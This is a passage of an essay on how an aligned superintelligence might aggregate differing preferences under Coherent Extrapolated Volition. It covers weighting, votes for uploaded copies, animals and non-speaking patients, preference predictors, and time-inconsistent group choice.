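so Ann gets her way unless Bob's weight is more than 5/3 of hers. Doubling Bob's scale has the same effect as doubling his weight, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one scale or one weight to another.

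The economist Peter Diamond objected to one of Harsanyi's assumptions. If Ann and Bob have equal claims to a kidney, many people think that tossing a coin is fairer than giving it to Ann. A weighted sum cannot reflect this, because if the two outcomes are equally good, a coin toss between them is no better than either. Arbital suggests a coin toss when two people want different juices and a helper can bring only one, so CEV as described there may not fit Harsanyi's formula either.

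One way to put people on a common scale is to give each person's best outcome a value of 1 and their worst a value of 0. But this gives the same range to someone whose worst outcome is a dull lunch and someone whose worst outcome is torture. Shulman and Bostrom raise a related worry about all methods that give equal say based on choices alone. Such methods ignore how complex a mind is and what it feels, so a digital thermostat that "prefers" 20 degrees might count as much as a human.

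*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a common fallback, which is to identify the options that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off. This avoids comparing the strength of different people's preferences, but X and Y both qualify, so Ann and Bob are no closer to a decision. CEV also requires that comparison. When Yudkowsky lets a strong preference held by 10 percent of people defeat a weak one held by 60 percent, he assumes a unit of strength that his essay does not define.

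### Whose opinion should count for more

Equal weights are the natural starting point, and Yudkowsky defends them with a thought experiment. People may advise him on what a superintelligence should do, but he deletes their names from the advice before reading it. Someone who can't ask to be given the world has little reason to ask that any other individual be given it, so equal treatment is what everyone is most likely to accept. A commenter on Arbital doubts that equal weights would prevent conflict, because they would take much influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, whose cooperation the project needs. These groups might prefer weights based on the influence people have now. The commenter adds that "equal" still leaves open whether to count only the living, or also the dead and future generations.

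Equal votes also ignore how strongly people feel. If a win is worth 1 to each of the 300 medical researchers who favoured malaria and 3 to each of the 200 who favoured Alzheimer's disease, majority rule picks malaria, but a rule that counts intensity picks Alzheimer's by 600 to 300, which gives the group more total satisfaction. But if stronger preferences count for more, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. The payments in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule discourage this, but they favour rich people, who can pay more to get the outcome they want. Inspecting an upload's mind might show that it was lying, but would not show how many units of Ann's excitement equal one of Bob's.

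Expertise has the clearest mathematical support, at least for questions that have a right answer. If voters make independent judgements on a yes-or-no question, and neither answer is more likely beforehand, the group is right most often when a voter who is correct with probability p has the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

An expert who is right 90 percent of the time then has about 5.4 times the weight of an amateur who is right 60 percent of the time, so it takes six such amateurs to outvote her. This weighting would suit the question of whether a flood barrier will hold, but not the question of whether the town should spend its money on a barrier or a school, because nobody can check who is usually right about that.

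A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested giving more weight to wise people. Yudkowsky dislikes the idea, because programmers who chose a test of wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy. Wise people can't choose the test either, because the test is needed to identify them. He would rather extrapolate everyone towards the wisdom they admire. If that worked, weights for factual expertise would also be unnecessary, because everyone, once extrapolated, would know what the experts know.

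The remaining candidate is a person's stake in the outcome. If a barrier protects 200 houses on a flood plain, the people who live there have far more to lose than people on the hill, and it seems unfair for those on the hill to outvote them. But the people on the hill may be paying for the barrier, and the two groups could argue for years about whose stake is larger. Weighting by stake also discounts people who care about others. Most abolitionists had never been slaves and owned none, so they had little personal stake in slavery, while slave owners had a large one. The slaves had the largest stake, but weighting by stake would have helped them only in a society that already counted their interests.

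A collective could weight opinions differently for different questions, with experts judging whether the barrier will hold and residents having the most say over where it goes. Somebody would have to decide how to classify each question, and opinions about that would need weights too. Yudkowsky would stop this regress by starting with everyone now alive and letting their extrapolated wishes choose any later rule. Two days after he wrote down his rules about coherence, he decided that a strong enough agreement should be able to replace them. People would then not be stuck with the programmers' first attempt, though it would still influence which rules come later.

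### Votes for copies

Ten people vote on a proposal, and it loses six to four. One of the four supporters then makes three copies of herself, who all agree with her. The proposal now wins seven to six, although nobody has changed their mind.

The slogan "one upload, one vote" does not settle whether this is fair, because it can mean two things. If it means one vote for every running upload, whoever can afford the most hardware wins elections. At the estimated $40,000 an hour per upload, running three copies for an hour on election day would cost $120,000, or much less if hardware becomes as cheap as Hanson expects. If it means one vote for every person who was uploaded, people have to share their vote with their copies, which Shulman and Bostrom suggest as one possible reform. The supporter and her three copies would each have a quarter of a vote, and the proposal would still lose by six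 to four. If two of the copies later changed their minds, it would lose by 6.5 to 3.5.

Sharing a vote works well for fresh copies but less well as they diverge. After twenty years, the four may have different families, jobs and politics, and a quarter of a vote each would look like a penalty for how they were born. A society could give copies full votes at a certain age, but it would have to decide whether to count subjective or calendar years. If the voting age were eighteen, a copy running at 100 times human speed would reach it in about 66 days under the first rule, but would wait 1,800 subjective years under the second.

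Dividing one vote among a person's copies causes problems too. A thief who made a million illegal copies of somebody would leave her with about a millionth of a vote. If the shares of deleted copies returned to the survivors, each copy would gain influence when the others died. A biological person and her upload would also have to share one vote, or rich people could double their votes by being scanned. Perrier (2026) argues more generally in *Post-AGI Economies* that if minds can copy, merge and split, economists have no stable list of people whose welfare to compare. Some institution has to decide who counts as the same agent, and its decision partly determines which policies come out best.

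Preference profiles are simpler because duplicating the file that records Maria's opinions does not create anyone with a claim to a vote. A collective of profiles should therefore count each owner once.

Claims to resources are harder to divide than votes. If uploads are conscious, four copies in pain suffer four times as much as one, even if they share a single vote. Shulman and Bostrom apply this to digital minds in general. They use the term super-beneficiary for a being that gets far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. Digital minds might qualify because they need few resources to run, think fast or feel pleasures beyond the human range. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, they would get 120 times as much life from it. Under an equally weighted sum, they would then get nearly all the resources.

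Even a universal basic income would have to fall below what a human needs to live if digital minds multiplied quickly and received equal payments. A government could prevent this by favouring humans or restricting copying. Shulman and Bostrom warn that arguments for favouring humans resemble past excuses for oppression, but they find limits on reproduction more defensible. Human societies would surely restrict reproduction too if people could produce a baby every few minutes.

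They also describe a compromise for a very rich future, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. Someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing would consider this about 99.99 percent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might consider it more than 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because even their share would far exceed what humanity owns today. The bargain would be hard to keep when one side vastly outnumbers the other. Designers could create a majority of digital minds who want to keep it, but then the humans who benefit would have engineered that consent.

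### Bargains, parliaments and separate universes

Ann and Bob could bargain instead of adding up their utilities. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the two people's gains over what they would get without one. Suppose that Ann and Bob would get nothing without an agreement, and consider a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. The product is

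p × 0.6(1 − p)

which is largest when p is one half. Doubling Bob's scale doubles the product for every lottery, so the best lottery stays the same. Nobody has to compare Ann's feelings with Bob's.

The result depends on bargaining power instead of that comparison. If Ann can get an outcome worth 0.4 without Bob's consent, the product becomes (p − 0.4) × 0.6(1 − p), and her chance of getting X rises to 70 percent. Shulman and Bostrom think that weights based on bargaining come "perilously close to 'might makes right'". Such weights also give no guidance to people who want to help somebody with no bargaining power.

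Nick Bostrom's moral parliament is a more structured kind of bargaining. He designed it for a person who is unsure which ethical theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and the delegates negotiate. Arbital applies the model to people's extrapolated wishes, where a minority can put most of its influence into the decision it cares about most. Suppose 100 delegates each have ten units of influence to divide among ten issues. If 90 of them put one unit into every issue, and the other ten put all their units into a single issue, the minority wins that issue by 100 to 90 but has no say on the other nine.

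Delegates also need to know what happens if they fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version, each would have a chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in this, which Arbital now acknowledges. Suppose that one percent of people truly want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Without a deal, everyone else can expect

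0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would do better to give that one percent all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create hell. In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts this as sufficient reason to reject the random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably notice such a flaw, potentially including himself, can't be relied on to implement CEV.

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes that a superintelligence run a separate simulated universe for each person and continually adjust it to that person's wishes, so that values never have to be merged. People could visit each other or share a universe, with a right to "divorce". This would be easier for uploads than for other people, since uploads are already software.

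Giving each person a private universe would help with disputes about how each person should live, but many wishes concern other people. Somebody who hates cruelty does not want her neighbour to torture conscious beings in a private universe, even if she never learns of it. Yampolskiy suggests that the other inhabitants could be characters without consciousness, but someone would have to enforce that. He also acknowledges that people with extreme preferences might sabotage other universes, and that the superintelligence would have to divide computing power among the universes. Dividing it again raises the question of how much weight each person should get, since a person with a thousand copies might ask for a thousand universes.

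Yudkowsky considered satisfying each person's wishes separately, and accepted this as a possible final arrangement but not as a starting point. People who decide collectively can later choose to make everyone independent, but people who start out independent have no shared procedure for correcting the rules that separate them. A libertarian could object that the majority might never grant independence, and Yudkowsky admits that his plan is wrong if libertarianism is correct.

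*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues, more fundamentally, that the preferences people report may not reflect their welfare or what is morally acceptable, so even a perfect aggregation rule could produce a bad result. Finding the best outcome would also be computationally intractable, and people could gain by misreporting what they want. Nor does a single aggregate suit the many uses of AI or the variety of human interests. CEV addresses some of these objections, because it extrapolates beyond reported preferences and does not rely on people's honesty, but this extrapolation makes the computation much harder.

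Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have many AI systems, each following norms negotiated for its role by the people it affects. Patients, doctors and insurers might agree on how a medical assistant should behave without agreeing on what the future should look like. A society of uploads could do the same with separate institutions for hospitals, courts and research. Each agreement would cover less, so people would have less to disagree about. But some decisions, such as how many copies the available hardware should run, need a single answer for everyone. Before people could vote on the number of copies, they would have to decide whether the existing copies get a vote.

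## Minds that cannot state their preferences

A badly behaved superintelligence could harm a newborn baby, a man with advanced dementia or a chicken, but none of them can fill in a survey or argue at a meeting. CEV covers the baby and the man, because it extrapolates the wishes of every living human. It leaves out the chicken, whose interests count only as far as people care about them. Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV) instead. It would extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being, meaning any that can have good or bad experiences, including animals and any computer programs that turn out to be sentient.

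### Why not leave it to people?

Moret compares CEV to two imaginary versions of it, one that extrapolates only the chief executive of the company that builds the superintelligence and one that extrapolates only men. The executive or the men might decide after long reflection to treat everybody else as equals, but nobody left out of the procedure would want to depend on that. Animals are in the same position under ordinary CEV, because it extrapolates only humans.

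Moret thinks animals would be worse off under a human-only CEV than women would be under a men-only one. People tend to care most about those who resemble them, and a man resembles a woman far more than he resembles a fish. People also raise and kill animals on factory farms for what Moret considers an almost negligible gain in taste. If men had treated women that way, a men-only CEV would look much more dangerous than it does. He argues that this history should therefore make us less confident in a human-only CEV.

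The worst outcomes Moret considers involve more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. A civilisation that loves nature might spread wildlife to other planets, where most animals might live badly, as he thinks they do here. It might also run simulations of evolution so detailed that the simulated animals feel pain. Animals and programs are easier to harm on this scale than people. Programs are easy to copy and wild populations sustain themselves without supervision, whereas miserable people would rebel or stop having children. Moret claims only that the chance of such an outcome is not negligible. Readers who distrust arguments from small chances of enormous harm may discount this part, but the comparison with the men-only version does not depend on it.

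Arbital gives several reasons for leaving animals out. If people would decide on reflection that squirrels deserve a say, a human-only CEV will give them one. If people would not, including squirrels from the start would make a mistake permanent. Moret replies that the same reasoning would justify extrapolating only the chief executive. Arbital concedes that this argument, on its own, would let the project's contributors extrapolate only themselves, but rules that out on grounds of fairness and the need for support. People who are left out, unlike animals, can object or start a fight over who controls the world.

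But very young children can't either, nor can tribes that have never heard of AI, and Arbital includes both, partly because it would be "jerkish" to ignore powerless people who will live in the resulting future. Moret replies that animals are also powerless and will have to live in that future too. He seems right that fairness gives no reason to stop at human beings. The need for coordination may give one, because rival groups could quickly agree to include "every living human", and a quarrel over whether to add fish might wreck the agreement. Moret himself accepts that pressing for SCEV against powerful people who prefer CEV could cause a backlash that leaves animals worse off. He therefore claims only that there are very strong reasons for SCEV, not that anybody should adopt it all things considered.

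Arbital also argues that animals may not need votes. Once a superintelligence can provide almost anything, few people would gain much from hurting animals, so a small minority who strongly opposed it should get their way. This is plausible for farming, because a superintelligence could presumably make meat without animals, but less plausible for wild animals. Many people value wilderness as it is, including predators and winter food shortages, and might oppose changing it as strongly as others favour doing so. A human-only CEV could therefore end factory farming and still spread animal suffering to other planets by creating nature reserves there.

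### A mollusc's weight and a squirrel's wishes

Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, and he cites strong evidence that vertebrates and many invertebrates are sentient. He grants that most people would probably vote against equal consideration for animals, but replies that deciding by such a vote presupposes that only people have a claim to be heard. Earlier societies would have excluded many powerless humans by the same method.

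This is a good argument for admitting the mollusc, but it does not settle how much the mollusc should count. One common approach multiplies the probability that an animal is sentient by the strength of its experiences compared with a person's. If a mollusc has a 10 percent chance of being sentient, and would feel one hundredth as much as a person if it were, its weight is

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

so a thousand molluscs would count as much as one person. The sum is simple, but nobody knows how to measure the second number, and estimates of the first vary widely.

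Another objection is that animals may have nothing to extrapolate. CEV extrapolates people's wishes partly in the way they want them extrapolated, and a squirrel has no wishes about how this should be done. Moret answers that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either. The superintelligence would do the extrapolating in both cases, and squirrels might be easier to model because their brains are simpler. He admits that nobody has any idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want.

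The difficulty is how much extrapolation would have to change the squirrel's mind. CEV gives little influence to wishes that are distant, in Yudkowsky's sense, from the present mind. A short extrapolation, the animal equivalent of Fred and the diamond, might be a squirrel that would avoid a trap if it knew the nuts were bait. A squirrel that understands property law is so distant from any living squirrel that its opinions should have almost no influence. SCEV could still use the short extrapolations, which mostly concern food, pain, fear and company.

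Some of those wishes conflict. A wolf wants to eat the deer, and Arbital describes a scenario in which extrapolated animals outvote humanity and choose to become "God-Emperors" who rule over other suffering animals. Moret replies that the victims would also have votes, and that hardly any desire is stronger than the desire to escape intense suffering. Under CEV, by contrast, only people who happen to care about such suffering would vote against it. The reply is fair where torture is concerned, but it does not cover outcomes in which people lose most of what they value without anyone suffering.

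### Past, present and future views

Some people who cannot state a preference now are in a different position from the squirrel. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) distinguishes children who can already make a medical decision, children who will be able to later, and children who never will. It begins with Hannah, a 12-year-old based on a British case from 2008. Her heart was failing, and she refused a transplant although she knew what refusal meant. The real girl later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad.

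A baby can't refuse anything in words, but if all goes well it will become an adult with opinions, including about how others treated it. Someone deciding on its behalf can try to predict those opinions. For a man with dementia, the family can consider what he used to want. Some people have never been able to make such decisions for themselves and never will.

| | Past considered view | Present likes and dislikes | Likely future considered view |
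|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adult with advanced dementia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adult who has never been able to decide | No | Yes | No |
| Animal | No | Yes | No |

The last two rows match because the same evidence is missing in both, which implies nothing about whose life matters more. Losing language is different from losing the ability to decide. Someone who can't speak after a stroke may still understand every question and be able to answer by pointing, so a collective should ask them.

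With food, care and time, a baby will likely grow into an adult who can state a view, but a squirrel will not, even when fully grown. Under SCEV, the squirrel's view would be the one it would have with a much better mind, but it will never have such a mind unless somebody rebuilds its brain.

Even a baby's future view isn't fixed, though. Wilkinson and colleagues describe self-reinforcing preferences, where making a choice for a child makes the child more likely to approve of it later. A girl raised as a violinist may be glad of it at thirty, but she might have been just as glad to have grown up on a farm. A superintelligence that could influence her upbringing could therefore get her to approve of almost anything. One remedy would be to count only what she would want under nearly every upbringing she might have, which applies CEV's idea of coherence to the possible lives of one person. This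 would probably secure her health and an education, and leave her parents to decide whether she learns the violin.

The evidence about such views is also one-sided, because if Hannah had died after refusing the transplant, nobody could have asked her at 18 whether she had been right.

### Asking someone who knows them

An old way to represent people who can't state their preferences is to appoint someone to speak for them. When adult patients lose the ability to decide, doctors in many countries ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, combined 16 studies that tested how well representatives predict patients' choices. Patients who could still answer said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a severe illness near the end of life, and their relatives or chosen representatives tried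 to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 19,526 predictions, the representatives were right 68 percent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment preferences with them.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes relatives as no better than chance at predicting what a patient wants. That is too harsh if the choice is between accepting and refusing a treatment, because relatives are right more often than the half of the time expected from guessing. The paper also reports that about 30 percent of patients change their preferences unpredictably, so a wife who remembered her husband's views perfectly would still sometimes be wrong about what he wants now.

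Most of these representatives had presumably known the patient for years, shared a language with them and could imagine being in their position. Someone who represents a hen has none of these advantages, and nobody can measure their accuracy, because the hen can't give an answer to compare with theirs. A representative who farms hens also has a financial interest in getting the hen's preferences wrong.

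Proxies also change the distribution of power in a collective. A mother who votes for three small children casts four votes. If she votes for what she wants rather than what they will want, the rule quadruples her influence and does nothing for them. Similarly, an animal-rights group given a billion votes on behalf of fish would gain power whether or not the fish benefited.

### Predicting from records

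Computers might guess patients' preferences better than relatives do. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits the usual version of this idea to Annette Rid and David Wendler, who in 2014 proposed surveying many people about their circumstances, values and preferred treatments, and using the correlations to predict what an unconscious patient would choose. For a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection, this patient preference predictor would report what similar women said about going into intensive care.

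Critics objected that even a correct prediction based on her age and sex does not respect her as an individual. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* repeats this complaint, arguing that treatment should reflect a patient's own values and not broad correlations in the population. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* with a version that would train a language model on what the patient had written and said, creating a preference profile for medical use.

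*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reported the first test of a predictor built with machine learning, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The predictor's average accuracy was up to 70.6 percent, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). Two of its developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the personalised predictor as technically too optimistic. The result is encouraging but modest, and because the 68 percent for relatives came from other patients facing other questions, a difference of under three points does not show that the program is better. The tested predictor also did not use a language model trained on each patient's writing, and in April 2026 Earp and colleagues had not yet finished or formally tested their own prototype.

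Earp and colleagues cite the normalised 85 percent accuracy of Park and colleagues' profiles as a reason for optimism. But many patients have never considered whether they would want a breathing machine, and profiles are least reliable on questions that are new to the people they represent. Critics add that language models give different answers when somebody rewords a question politely. Earp and colleagues accept this, but reply that relatives are also sensitive to wording, so the fair test is to compare models and relatives on the same patients.

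Checking the predictions is harder. Patients who have lost the ability to decide can't confirm a prediction about them, and those who recover may have changed because of the illness. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability. They also discuss a proposal by Ballantyne and Style to let people read and correct the predictions in advance. This would suit a collective of profiles well, because owners could approve their profiles while they still understood them. Few people would do so unprompted, though. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never even record their wishes about treatment.

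A baby has no record to draw on, so a predictor would have to rely on how other babies turned out. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that researchers would need to wait years to find out whether the prediction was right. They advise against predicting the considered views of people who will never be able to form any. A predictor would have no examples to learn from for these people or for squirrels, because no member of either group has ever become able to decide.

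### Watching what animals work for

Animals reveal some preferences through their behavior. Animal-welfare researchers offer animals a choice between two pens, or make them work to reach something. In one kind of test, a hen has to push open a weighted door, and the experimenter adds weight until the hen gives up. Suppose she will push up to 1,000 grams to reach food after a day without any, 750 grams to reach loose earth for a dust bath, and 100 grams to reach an empty pen. The dust bath is then worth about three quarters as much effort to her as a meal, so a farmer would be wrong to consider it a luxury.

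This is better evidence than a proxy's guess, because it comes from the animal and takes her effort. But it measures what Yudkowsky would call the hen's decision, not her volition. She can't express a preference for a vaccine by pushing a door, because she doesn't know what a vaccine does. She may choose rich food that makes her ill. A hen that has never seen loose earth may ignore it at first, and choosing one cage over another doesn't show that she wants either.

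The test also only works for comparing one animal's preferences with each other. A pig can push a heavier door than a hen, but that doesn't mean the pig cares more. Expressing each result as a share of the effort the animal makes for food would put pigs and hens on a common scale, but only by assuming that a meal matters equally to both. This is the same problem as comparing Ann's scale with Bob's, except that we can't ask the animals.

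### From preference to welfare

When doctors can't find out what a patient wants or would want, they ask what would be good for the patient. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend this "best interests" standard for people who will never be able to decide, with some weight for their present likes and dislikes. A collective could apply the same standard to animals, but it would then need a theory of what is good for them. A theory based on health might favour keeping a hen in a small cage, where she is safe from foxes. A theory based on natural behaviour would favour a yard, where she can scratch and dust-bathe but may get eaten. Letting the hen choose between them might give some evidence, but she would choose without knowing about the risk from foxes.

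This changes what kind of system the collective is. CEV was supposed to spare its programmers from writing down their own idea of a good life. If the collective adds the welfare of animals to Harsanyi's weighted sum of people's preferences, the total becomes

W = (w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ) + (v₁B₁ + … + vₘBₘ)

Here each B measures how good the outcome is for one animal, and each v is that animal's weight. Somebody has to define B and decide how much of it is worth a unit of U. If the programmers decide, they have written their own values into the system after all. If extrapolated humanity decides, animals again depend on human concern, which Moret wanted to avoid.

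Moret would say that SCEV needs no separate B, because every sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. But attributing this wish to a mollusc without observing any choice relies on a theory of welfare, even if it is described as a preference. The theory is fairly safe, since hardly anyone thinks that agony is good for an animal. It supports his argument about vast suffering much better than it supports giving animals a say on everything else.

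Mistakes in measuring welfare could also do great harm. Moret worries that a system designed to value digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to recognise some unfamiliar form of suffering. A system that ignored digital minds would have less reason to create them. In the most extreme case, a sign error would make the system pursue the opposite of what everybody wanted.

### When animals outnumber people

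Small weights can add up to a large total. If w is the weight of one animal compared with one person, animals outweigh eight billion people when their number exceeds

8 billion / w

If each chicken counts one third as much as a person, it would take more than 24 billion chickens to outweigh everyone alive. A population of 26 billion would be enough, because it would count as much as about 8.7 billion people. If each chicken counts one hundredth as much, it would take more than 800 billion.

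People would still win some decisions when chickens outweigh them, because a weighted sum counts how much each side stands to gain or lose. Chickens have no stake, for example, in where a city puts its concert hall. Suppose that better housing for 26 billion chickens would lower each person's satisfaction by one unit. If it gave each chicken half a unit, before weighting, the chickens' total would be 26 billion × ⅓ × ½, or about 4.3 billion, and the people would win with 8 billion. If it gave each chicken two units, the chickens would win with about 17.3 billion. Someone who accepts the weight of one third could reasonably say that this result is right and seems strange only because nobody has counted chickens before.

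Others would give these minds' preferences less weight. This can keep chickens from outweighing humans, but with any fixed weight above zero, a large enough population still would. Small animals and digital minds that need little computing power could be numerous enough to outweigh humans at almost any weight people chose.

A collective could instead give all animals together a fixed share of the influence, say 20 percent. Eight billion people would share the other 80 percent, and each of 26 billion chickens would have about one thirteenth of a person's weight. People could never lose control just because animals outnumbered them. But if the number of chickens doubled, each chicken's weight would halve, even though each would feel as much pain as before. The 20 percent would also be a political compromise, with no more basis in the animals' interests than any other figure.

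Another response is to give animals protection without votes, such as a rule against causing them severe suffering. Unlike votes, this protection would not gain weight as the number of animals grew. It would also rely on pain and fear, which are easier to recognise than an animal's preferences about city planning. The rule would prevent most of the outcomes that Moret fears. It would still need a limit, because people need food and ploughing a field probably kills many small animals, some of them painfully.

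The numbers become harder to manage once a superintelligence can decide which minds exist. *After Alignment*, by Dearnaley and Herd, discusses Dearnaley's claim that if animals had votes, humans would be "optimized away". This is the problem of super-beneficiaries again. If the resources that support one person could support 100 contented chickens with a weight of one third each, replacing the person with the chickens would multiply the weighted total by about 33.

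Moret anticipates a version of this problem. If SCEV told the AI to satisfy everybody who would exist after it acted, the AI could create a trillion digital minds with one trivial wish each, grant those wishes and ignore everyone else. He therefore has the AI consult only the beings that exist when it makes each decision. The present members would presumably refuse to create a trillion voters with trivial wishes, because they would know that new minds join once they exist.

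The rule stops the AI from choosing its own electorate, but it lets the existing electorate choose the next one. A group with a narrow majority could create a billion minds that agree with it and keep its majority permanently. Moret expects extrapolated minds to be too wise to do this, but their knowledge of how the rule works would let them exploit it. His rule also gives beings no say in whether they are created, just as people not yet born have none. If the present members decided to fill a planet with wild animals, the animals' preferences could count against the plan only once the animals were living there.

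## Members with different time horizons

Filling a planet with wild animals would take centuries, and people who want the same things may still disagree about how long to wait for them. Economists describe a person's patience by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a benefit for each year she has to wait. When the members of a group have different discount factors, the group may make a plan and later abandon it, even though no member has changed their mind.

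### How two consistent people make an inconsistent pair

Suppose Ann's discount factor is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9, and the pair picks whichever option has the higher total value, with equal weights. They choose today between 10 units of benefit each now and 12 each next year. They also plan for the same choice in ten years.

| Choice, as seen today | Value of 10 each | Value of 12 each | The pair prefers |
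|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now or 12 in year 1 | 20 | 16.8 | 10 |
| 10 in year 10 or 12 in year 11 | 3.50 | 3.77 | 12 |

In both cases, Ann alone would take the 10 and Bob alone would wait for the 12. The pair switches because Ann discounts future benefits much faster than Bob does. A unit of benefit ten years away is worth about 0.35 to Bob and 0.001 to Ann, so Bob's preference almost entirely determines the total. As the date gets closer, Ann's preference counts for more. By year 8 the pair prefers the 10 again, and in year 10 they take it.

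An outsider could exploit this. Suppose the pair starts with a claim to 10 each in year 10. They swap it for 12 each in year 11. When year 10 comes, they swap the 12 each for 9 each immediately, because the total of 18 is more than 16.8, the combined discounted value of the later payments. Both members end up with 9 instead of 10.

Large groups behave the same way. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a benefit t years away has an average value of 1/(1 + t). Delaying the benefit from now until next year halves its value, but delaying it from year 99 to year 100 reduces its value by only about one percent, so the group would always plan to be more patient later than it is now.

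### The theorem

Adding up values is only one way to combine preferences, but Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that other ways have the same trouble. They suppose that everyone in the group shares one stream of benefits, c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, and that member i values it at

Uᵢ = uᵢ(c₀) + δᵢ·uᵢ(c₁) + δᵢ²·uᵢ(c₂) + …

Here δᵢ is the member's discount factor and uᵢ says how much the member likes what the group gets in a given year. Each member is therefore perfectly consistent. The group's own preferences have to form a smooth utility function that meets two conditions:

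- *Unanimity*: if every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- *Time consistency*: the group ranks two streams the same way if both start a year later, after an identical first year. Years in which the two streams are the same make no difference to the ranking.

If all the members have different discount factors, the group's preferences qualify only if they match those of a single member. If several members share a discount factor, the group can combine their tastes, but it has to ignore everyone else's.

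A compromise between Ann's 0.5 and Bob's 0.9 works for single benefits at known dates. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) proves that a consistent rule must use a geometric mean of the members' discount factors if it respects unanimity on such choices and meets a version of Arrow's independence condition. With equal weights, that mean is √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.67, and the pair would take the 10 every time.

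The compromise fails when benefits are spread over three years or more. Suppose a new budget would give Ann and Bob each 48 more units now, 140 fewer next year and 100 more the year after.

Ann: 48 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = +3

Bob: 48 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100 = +3

Compromise: 48 − 0.67 × 140 + 0.45 × 100 ≈ −1

Both members want the new budget, Ann because of the first year and Bob because of the third, but the group rejects it. Jackson and Yariv's proof shows how to build an example like this for any group discount factor that differs from every member's. Uncertain dates make it hard to combine members' preferences even when each option brings only one benefit. According to *Monotone additive statistics* (2021), dictatorship is the only option in that case if the group must maximise expected discounted value in the usual way, although a wider class of preferences avoids it.

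Majority voting doesn't help either. Jackson and Yariv show that if no majority shares a discount factor, and the group can choose among enough different streams, some of the votes will form a cycle. So the member with the middle discount factor won't always get her way, unlike the middle voter in a vote on levels of pollution.

### Sixty planners in a laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment with 60 participants at UCLA. Each participant acted alone as a planner and made 38 choices between sets of payments to three members. The computer then paid another participant as one of those members. The experimenters gave the members invented discount factors and converted later payments into what they would be worth today, so nobody had to wait for the money.

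In one choice, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2 and the second had 0.9. The planner could give each of them 105 cents immediately or 160 cents one period later. After discounting, the earlier payment was worth 105 to each member, and the later one was worth 32 to the first and 144 to the second. Another choice delayed both payments by one more period, so the earlier payment was worth 21 and 95, and the later one 6 and 130. The third member got 80 in every case. A planner who wants the highest total takes the earlier payment in the first choice and the later payment in the second.

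In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) report that three quarters of the planners were present-biased, meaning they were less patient about immediate payments than about distant ones. Only one planner, fewer than 2 percent of the group, was consistent. About a third chose as if they cared only about the total, while the others also disliked inequality.

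These figures don't show that anybody broke a plan. Most participants saw only the converted payments, so a planner who picked the larger total each time would count as present-biased. Millner and Heal (2016) add in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that the planners made one-off choices. To test consistency, the experimenters would have had to pay out the first part of a chosen plan and then ask the planner whether to continue with the rest.

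### Commitments and dictators

Ann and Bob could sign a binding contract today to wait for the 12. It would stop outsiders from exploiting them, but by year 10 Ann would have good reason to regret it. The 12 would be worth only 6 to her then, so she would lose 4 units under the contract and Bob would gain 0.8.

Sometimes a group can't carry out its best plan without such a contract. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, describe two people who own a hotel and earn $3 million a year each. They can expand it at any time. In the year they do so, each loses $1 million instead of earning anything, and after that each earns $6 million a year. One owner has a discount factor of 2/3 and the other 1/3. From their formula, the plans are worth the following amounts, in millions of dollars:

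| When they expand | Patient owner | Impatient owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best plan is to wait two years and then expand. But after two years the hotel is unchanged, so owners who repeat the calculation will decide to wait another two years. They will postpone the expansion forever, which is worth only 13.5 million.

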